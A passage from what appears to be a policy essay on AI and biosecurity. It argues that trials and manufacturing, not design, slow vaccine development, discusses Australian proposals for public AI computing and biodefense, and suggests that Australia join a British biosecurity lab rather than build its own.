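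Trials and manufacturing are the slowest steps in making a vaccine, and faster design would not remove them. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but these steps took up most of the time until American regulators authorised it in December. AI might save more time by spotting an outbreak a week earlier, when there are fewer contacts to trace.

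Some Australians have asked for parts of this. In an EIN Presswire release about the open letter on imported DNA, Soroush Pour said Australia needed to be "proactive with biodefense". The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* calls for a costed national plan for public AI computing, funded partly by a proposed 2.5% levy on the revenue of AI companies and data centre operators. The Academy lists biosecurity, bushfires, floods and the Great Barrier Reef among the problems that Australian-built AI could address. The plan would give scientists some of the computing they need, but it does not include a dedicated biosecurity laboratory.

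Australia might get more for its money by joining the British project than by copying it. The Cabinet Office says the Lab will work with partners in other countries, and Australia already has an agreement with Britain on AI safety. CSIRO could offer its expertise in animal diseases in exchange for access to the Lab's detection tools, which Australian health departments would need to test on their own data before an outbreak.
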